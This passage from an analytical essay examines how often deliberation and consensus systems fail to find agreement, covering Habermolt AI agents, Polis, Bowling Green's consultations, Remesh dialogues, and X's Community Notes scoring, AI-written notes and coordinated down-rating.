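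In a more recent field use, AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users on the public platform Habermolt. Low and colleagues report 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The platform always selects a winner and sets no endorsement threshold, so the number of deliberations that failed to reach consensus is undefined.

Some features of the platform could cause searches to fail. When an agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent updates its list, so a statement that all the users would accept can rank below an older one for some time. The opinions may also represent the users poorly. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same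 phrase. If agents blur the differences between users, they can miss a disagreement as easily as a compromise.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the agents and giving a policymaker something to act on. This matches the earlier worry that a system can win endorsement with empty content, although no people rated the statements.

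### Polis in Taiwan and Austria

Public consultations usually test many more statements on larger groups, with thresholds that are easier to meet. One of the best-known Polis conversations concerned how Taiwan should regulate ride-hailing services such as Uber. It was part of a public process called vTaiwan and contributed to later legislation. Austria used Polis in its national citizens' assembly on climate, the Klimarat, with separate conversations on energy, housing, and production and consumption.

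Polis applies no cut-off, so none of these conversations has an official success rate. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reanalyses all four and scores every statement by its agreement rate in the less supportive of two opinion groups, but it doesn't divide the statements into passes and failures.

It does include a score that suggests a way for consultations to overlook agreement. Let *p*A and *p*B be the agreement rates in the two groups, and suppose that everyone who doesn't agree disagrees. The score is then the chance that two voters, one drawn at random from each group, respond alike:

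(1 − *p*A)(1 − *p*B) + *p*A*p*B.

Shared rejection therefore raises this score just as shared acceptance does. Suppose only 10% of each group agrees with banning ride-hailing apps, and everyone else disagrees. The lower of the two groups' agreement rates is 10%, so the statement looks like a complete failure, but this score is 0.82. The two groups agree that the apps should stay legal. Unless somebody submits that as a statement, it won't appear in a list of the most widely supported statements. The remedy is to reverse widely rejected statements and put them to a vote.

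### Bowling Green, twice

Bowling Green, Kentucky, has held two large consultations of this kind. The first, in 2018, used Polis. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* describes over 2,000 participants, more than 600 statements and nearly 250,000 votes. It says that people agreed on most of what they wanted to talk about, including traffic, local development, job training and government accountability, but it also names immigration and LGBTQ rights as divisive issues.

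The second, What Could BG Be?, lasted 33 days in 2025. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and a local consultancy asked residents about the next 25 years. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls it the largest town hall in US history. A language-model tool called Sensemaker sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*, it also measured how much agreement or disagreement each idea attracted. The exact totals below come from Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*, and the averages are calculated from them.

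| | 2018 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Over 2,000 | 7,890 |
| Statements or ideas | Over 600 | 3,940 |
| Votes and other inputs | Nearly 250,000 | 1,034,868 |
| Average per participant | About 125 | 131 |
| Average per statement | About 400 | 263 |
| Share of statements an average participant voted on | About 20% | About 3% |

The closest thing to a pass rate for 2025 comes from a Google Cloud customer story: "Well over half the ideas had an agreement rate over 80%." More than 1,970 ideas therefore passed an 80% cut-off, and fewer fell short.

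The 80% is a share of everyone who voted on an idea, so it is a supermajority and not a bridging score. The number of votes is less of a problem, because with 263 votes, an 80% agreement rate has a margin of error of about five points if the voters on each idea were a random sample of the participants.

Sparse voting limits what anyone can learn about the failures. If each person voted on a random 3% of the ideas, two average participants in 2025 had voted on only about four of the same ideas, compared with about 26 in 2018. Analysts can still use the 2025 votes to measure support for individual ideas, but not to find pairs of residents who never accept the same idea, which is one of the best signs of a genuine conflict.

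WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports that Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute are behind a national successor to the project. It could be more informative about disagreement if its organisers had everyone in a fixed sample vote on the same statements.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

A harder case is the dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders on Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions and react to one another's answers. More than 100 people took part between April and July 2024, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* reports that the process produced collective statements, among them joint demands to world leaders, that each had at least 84% agreement on each side.

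This is an impressive result in the middle of a war, and it shows that acceptable statements existed for these participants at that threshold. But the 84% is the lowest figure in a final set that survived several rounds of drafting and selection. A success rate would also have to include the statements dropped along the way in its denominator. The participants also worked for peace, so a search among them should succeed more often than one among the two populations.

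Some statements could have reached 84% agreement by luck. Suppose 50 people vote on each side, and the true level of agreement with a statement is 75% on both. The statement will reach 84% on any given side about 9% of the time, and on both sides less than 1% of the time. Requiring support from each side separately therefore protects well against this error, unless the researchers test hundreds of statements whose true support falls just short.

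### Comparing the rates

Different thresholds may explain much of the gap between the 59% failure rate among small British groups and the pass rate of over half in Kentucky. Suppose that each member of a group of five has a 75% chance of endorsing any given statement, independently of the others. One statement then has a 24% chance of unanimous support, and the chance that at least one of two statements gets it is 42%, close to the 40.8% that Bakker and colleagues measured. So a level of support that would satisfy a 75% rule in a consultation can fail a unanimity rule in most rounds.

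The choice of questions also affects the failure rate. Bakker and colleagues excluded the half of their rounds in which everyone started on the same side. A public consultation counts uncontroversial subjects too, and its participants decide what to write about. If they mostly propose road repairs and parks, most ideas will pass, even if residents are deeply divided over immigration.

Counting topics instead of ideas doesn't solve this. Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas average 56 per subtopic. Even if only one idea in 20 could pass on a contested subtopic, 56 independent ideas would have a 94% chance of including at least one success. That idea might be "welcome newcomers", which doesn't settle any of the disputed questions about immigration. An organiser who wants a failure rate comparable with the small-group experiments would have to fix the questions in advance, state what counts as an answer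 to each, and report how many received no answer that met the threshold.

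## Failure rates in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, comes close to meeting those conditions. Volunteer contributors write short, sourced notes about posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Each post is a fixed question, each note is a candidate, and the same kind of threshold applies to every note. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can recalculate the results.

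### How X scores a note

The algorithm turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0. It then predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, reproduced this model and matched X's own decisions for 99.8% of notes. The first term, *μ*, is raters' general tendency to be favourable, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm infers viewpoints only from past ratings, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that negative values of *f*ᵤ correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

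The algorithm fits the model by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. In the version that Chuai and colleagues used, the penalty was 0.15 for the terms *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ, and 0.03 for the viewpoint factors. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness, so a note gets a high score only when viewpoint can't account for its support.

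In 2024, X's documentation listed a helpfulness score of 0.40 as the cut-off for most notes. The invented example below shows how two notes fare when *μ* is 0.3, raters are of average leniency and there is no penalty.

| Note | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Rating if *f*ᵤ = 1 | Rating if *f*ᵤ = −1 | Average if 90% of raters have *f*ᵤ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
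| Q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 |

Q has the higher average rating, because most of the raters happen to share its viewpoint. But only P passes the cut-off.

A note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". If its score passes the cut-off, it becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" and everyone can see it. If raters with different viewpoints agree that it is unhelpful, it becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful". According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a note keeps its original status if raters reach no consensus, so a note with hundreds of ratings can still be listed as "Needs More Ratings". The algorithm recalculates scores as ratings arrive until the status becomes fixed, which happened two weeks after submission according to the 2024 documentation.

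*Contributor scores*, a page of X's Community Notes documentation, says that contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings can count, and that the system filters out contributors whose own record is too poor.

The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In Li and Bakker's full sample, 13% of AI-written notes and 18% of human-written ones reached helpful status. When they recalculated the scores of 1,674 notes from a restricted set of raters, which left about eight ratings per note, only about 2% of either kind did.

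### Counting notes and counting posts

X displays roughly one note in ten. A study of 1.76 million notes by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported by Fortune (2025), found that X had left more than 90% of them unpublished. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that 88.5% of notes remained in "Needs More Ratings". Their figure is slightly lower partly because notes that raters agreed were unhelpful count as having reached consensus.

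A post can have several notes but needs only one good one, so the share of notes that fail may overstate the share of posts left without a note. Chuai and colleagues' data for November 2022 to July 2024 cover 437,396 notes on 233,908 posts. X displayed 43,782 of the notes (10%), on 35,265 of the posts (15%), but some of these notes later lost their helpful status.

| | Notes | Posts with a proposed note |
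| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing ever displayed | 90.0% | 84.9% |
| Nothing displayed that kept its status | 93.0% | 89.1% |

De and colleagues, whose Supernotes system writes new notes from existing ones, reported in 2024 that 91% of posts with a proposed note displayed none. They also reported that 12.5% of posts had a note that reached helpful status, although the 91% figure implies only 9%. The gap could exist because some notes later lost that status. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, 28% of the posts that had ever displayed a note had none that kept its status, and subtracting 28% of 12.5% leaves exactly 9%. But De and colleagues describe the 91% as posts whose notes were never attached, so the two figures may instead describe different samples.

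These rates are weak evidence of whether an acceptable note existed. A post in this data had 1.9 notes on average. Even if enough people had rated two notes and correctly rejected both, the usual 95% upper bound on the hit rate would be 78%. Most posts on X have had hardly any search compared with the Habermas Machine, which writes 64 candidates per phase.

Some posts may have no acceptable note because contributors disagree about whether the post is misleading. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues place about 69% of notes in such disputes. In the system's early days, its few writers agreed that a large majority of the posts were misleading. But raters may be less divided than writers, who cared enough to write a note.

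### What "Needs More Ratings" contains

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, is the most detailed attempt to break this status down. It analyses 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts, which X began to admit in late 2025, wrote 31,464 of them. Human contributors rate these notes in the same way as any others.

R Street divides the undecided notes into those that too few people had rated and those stopped by a filter labeled FIRM_REJECT in X's system. It describes the filter as blocking notes whose support comes mainly from one side of the political spectrum. R Street counts 7,040 AI notes as under-reviewed, and subtracting them from the undecided total gives the number blocked.

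| Outcome for AI notes | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, and displayed | 5,673 | 18.0% |
| Not helpful | 718 | 2.3% |
| Undecided, too few ratings | 7,040 | 22.4% |
| Undecided, blocked by the filter | About 15,460 | 49.1% |
| No status yet | About 2,580 | 8.2% |

R Street's summary attributes the undecided notes to a shortage of ratings. Its own figures imply that this explains only 31% of the undecided AI notes, and that the filter stopped the other 69%. R Street does not give the same breakdown for human notes, 79.5% of which were undecided.

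An under-reviewed note is no evidence of whether consensus was possible, because the group hasn't judged it. Some of these notes might well have passed. The DDIA study found a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes, mostly warnings about cryptocurrency scams. X displayed 3.1% of the account's notes. A scam warning is unlikely to divide left from right, so most of the roughly 41,000 failures probably reflect a lack of raters or interest.

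Blocked notes are harder to interpret, and R Street contradicts itself about them. Its introduction says that a blocked note stays undecided because raters with other viewpoints could still provide the missing support, but a later section says that more ratings could not change the status of such notes. The introduction fits the rating model better, since new ratings change a note's score and viewpoint factor. The later statement could be right if the filter ignores ratings that arrive after it has acted. It could also be right if it refers to notes whose status X has already fixed, but by then more ratings can't change an under-reviewed note's status either.

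The institute also gives two accounts of one-sided support. In one, the ratings are sharply polarised, and in the other, people on the opposite side haven't rated the note. Polarised ratings are evidence of real disagreement about the note, whereas missing ratings are another case of unfinished measurement, even if the note has dozens of supporters. Researchers could separate the two by counting each side's ratings in X's public data. Until someone does, the 31% is a minimum for the share of undecided AI notes that lacked the ratings needed for a judgement.

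### How many more notes would pass with more ratings

R Street estimates that if people rated all 7,040 under-reviewed notes, about 6,193 would be rated helpful, raising the display rate for AI notes from 18.0% to 37.7%. The estimate is based on each writer's "verdict success rate", the number of helpful notes divided by the number that raters judged either helpful or not helpful. The rate is 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones.

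That calculation leaves out the blocked notes, which are the most common outcome. An under-reviewed note that receives more ratings may end up blocked too. If blocked notes count as failures, the success rate among AI notes with a known outcome is

5,673 / (5,673 + 718 + 15,460) = 26%.

Applying this to the 7,040 notes gives about 1,830 more successes and a display rate of 24%. The true rate could be higher if many notes were blocked only because they lacked ratings from one side, but R Street's estimate holds only if the filter blocks none of the newly rated notes.

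At the current rate of rating, waiting longer would produce few additional verdicts. Of the notes that got a verdict, about three-quarters got it within 15 hours and 90% within about 45 hours. Based on these figures, an AI note still undecided after two days has about a 3% chance of getting a verdict later.

In a simulation, researchers know which notes are good, so they can count the good ones the system misses. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings distributed much as they are on X. When raters differed greatly in how readily they called notes helpful, the algorithm missed more than 80% of the helpful notes. Greater variation also reduced the share of bad notes that got through, so the algorithm published fewer notes of both kinds. The 80% figure comes from an unfavourable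 simulation setting and isn't an estimate for X, but it shows that a failure rate near the real one can arise even when every unpublished note counted is a helpful one.

### Whether better drafting helps

The Supernotes experiment tests the generator. A language model wrote 100 candidate notes for each post. For each candidate, a predictor trained on past ratings simulated a jury of raters, and the Community Notes algorithm combined the predicted ratings into a score. The system removed candidates that broke basic principles of fact-checking, then chose the remaining one with the highest score. This method estimates the score that decides whether a note passes, so it avoids a weakness of the Habermas Machine's predictor, which estimates a ranking.

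On 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, they also rated Supernotes as more helpful than ordinary summaries written by a language model, so the extra candidates and the selection step seem to have helped.

These results show that better notes could often have been written, but they do not show that the Supernotes would have passed. If an existing note has a helpfulness score of 0.15 and the Supernote would score 0.30, everyone might prefer the Supernote, but X would still display neither. The participants were also recruited for an experiment and had to read both notes, whereas contributors on X choose what to rate, and many notes go unread.

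Another reason for caution is that the predictor picked the most helpful existing note on a post about 70% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time on a post with two notes. Supernotes would also probably score lower with real raters than predicted, because candidates the predictor overrates are more likely to be selected.

A more direct test would use posts on which every note had failed after receiving plenty of ratings from both sides. Researchers would submit a Supernote to each post and show it to enough raters. If a Supernote passed and kept its status, the earlier failure on that post was a failed search.

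### AI and human notes on the same posts

R Street's data seem to show that better writers can avoid much of the failure. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. The rate was higher for AI notes in every main topic category, including politics (15.8% versus 5.7%).

But the AI accounts can write only about posts that enough users have flagged as potentially misleading, while human contributors can choose any post. Posts that many users have flagged probably also attract more raters. The AI accounts must also classify the post as misleading, whereas 17.6% of the human contributors' notes argued that the post was not misleading.

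Li and Bakker's field trial gives a better comparison. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and humans wrote 1,332 notes on some of the same posts.

X displayed 13.07% of these AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, whereas AI notes had the higher rate in R Street's data. The human figure is about twice the 8.9% for human notes in general. So the choice of posts alone could produce a gap as large as the one R Street found, at least if other AI accounts wrote about similar posts.

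However, the raw comparison is unfair to the AI writer, which had to wait for users to flag a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. Only 814 of the posts had both kinds, so the AI rate also includes many posts that no human chose to write about.

To remove these differences, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post. Across 663 posts, the AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with how far both scores fall below a cut-off of 0.40. Of the AI notes, 2.40% passed, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, but that difference is not significant.

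When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases. In the rest, the AI note got the higher rating 54.4% of the time. That is far below the 75.2% for Supernotes, but participants in the Supernotes experiment had to choose one of the two notes, and Li and Bakker's AI writer did not generate many candidates and select among them.

The improvement also varied by viewpoint. In one of Li and Bakker's models, AI authorship raised ratings on a 0-to-1 scale by about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. X's scoring model can attribute part of a one-sided gain to the note's viewpoint factor instead of its helpfulness score. Better drafting therefore does less to help a note pass than one would expect from the average rating.

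R Street's data could support a stronger test. AI accounts wrote 13.9% of all the notes that X displayed in the period. Some of these must have been on posts where human notes had already failed, which would show that an acceptable note was possible for those posts. Counting these posts would give a lower bound on failed searches without assuming anything about how similar the posts were. It would be better to count only posts where the failed notes had enough ratings from both sides, since a note that nobody read was not really rejected.

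### Raters who want no note

Raters can tick reasons for their verdicts, and these reasons suggest a limit to how much better drafting can help. Li and Bakker looked at ratings that found fault with a note and found that "note not needed" was the reason most overrepresented for AI notes. Raters ticked it in 36.6% of these ratings for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Complaints about bias, speculation and poor sources were all less common for AI notes.

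R Street gives examples of accurate AI notes that raters rejected as pointless. One identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another established that a public figure had attended a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

A better draft might resolve a complaint about bias or sources. But a rater who thinks the post needs no note may reject every draft, and if enough raters on one side feel that way, no note on that post can pass. A "not needed" rating is closer to evidence of genuine impossibility than a low score is, because the objection applies to every possible note. It is still imperfect evidence, since a rater may tick "not needed" when a note corrects a trivial detail but might welcome one that addressed the main claim.

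When no note on a post wins consensus, X could find out why by asking contributors whether the post needs a note at all, separately from any draft. If the two sides agreed that it did, the failure of the existing notes would be a reason to write more. If one side said no, further drafts would be much less likely to succeed.

### Notes that lose their helpful status

A note that passes the cut-off can still lose its helpful status, because ratings continue to arrive. Of the 43,782 displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost that status and disappeared. Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts, and notes on posts about science had about 31% lower odds.

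Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in the four hours before and after a note first appeared. The number of ratings rose by 39% on average, but by 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that survived. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, and people with opposed rating histories became more negative. Net upvotes increased more for the notes that later disappeared than for the survivors, but those notes still lost their status because the extra support was not shared across viewpoints.

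Chuai and colleagues then reran the algorithm without the ratings from opposed raters. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised or strategic rating, more than poor quality, explains why notes disappear.

The rerun supports only part of this conclusion. Removing a note's opponents will generally raise its score, whether or not their objections were fair. A bridging system is also meant to require these raters' agreement. If they mostly saw the note only after it appeared, the first verdict may have been a false consensus that the later ratings corrected. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

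Some notes would lose their status even if being displayed had no effect on their later ratings. X shows a note once its score passes the cut-off, and scores based on few ratings fluctuate. A note whose long-run score is 0.38, below the cut-off, may pass early by luck and then fall back. Stopping a search at the first statement that reaches the threshold is the same error, except that X keeps collecting ratings and can reverse it. To estimate the size of this effect, researchers could compare how often notes that barely passed and notes that passed easily lost their status.

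### Coordinated down-rating

People have sometimes organised to remove a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a case in which an account called Shadow of Ezra made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note refuting the claim reached helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note as not helpful. About 24 hours later, the note had returned to "Needs More Ratings". The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged its subscribers to rate notes.

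The timing suggests the campaign may have worked, but three in ten displayed notes lose their status anyway, so one disappearance doesn't prove it. Comparing the targeted notes with similar untargeted notes would be more convincing.

A campaign against a note would not need many participants. Chuai and colleagues counted an average of about 32 ratings per displayed note in the eight hours around its first appearance, and only two or three of these came from people with viewpoints opposed to the writer's. A dozen extra hostile ratings could therefore outnumber the ordinary opposition several times over. X requires contributors to rate ten notes before their ratings count, which excludes subscribers who sign up just to attack one note, but not those who already take part.

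A successful campaign against a note produces a kind of false "no consensus" that the other parts of a search can't cause. Someone wrote an acceptable note, the system displayed it, and raters with different viewpoints endorsed it. Then people who may not have judged the note on its merits changed the result. Researchers who read only the final status will count the note among those that never won agreement. X's public data include each note's status history, so researchers can list these notes separately.

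### Meta's version

Meta introduced a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States in 2025. The company's own description, *Community Notes*, gives no publication rate, so it can't show how Meta's failure rate compares with X's.

Some Community Notes rules could affect the failure rate. A published note can disappear and reappear for two weeks, after which its status locks. Contributors can't edit a note after submitting it, so a writer whose note narrowly fails can't revise it to address objections, whereas the Habermas Machine revises a statement after critiques. Raters can't change their ratings either, which protects a note from supporters who change their minds under pressure but also prevents raters from correcting mistakes.

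Meta asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, for a policy advisory opinion (PAO) on Community Notes. In *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta says that the number of raters needed for consensus depends on who they are and how many of them usually disagree. A note with 50 ratings from like-minded people may therefore lack the evidence for a verdict, while one with far fewer ratings from a mixed group may have enough. Even if Meta published its failure rate and the number of ratings per note, readers would still need to know how the ratings were spread across viewpoints to tell a shortage of raters from a lack of agreement.
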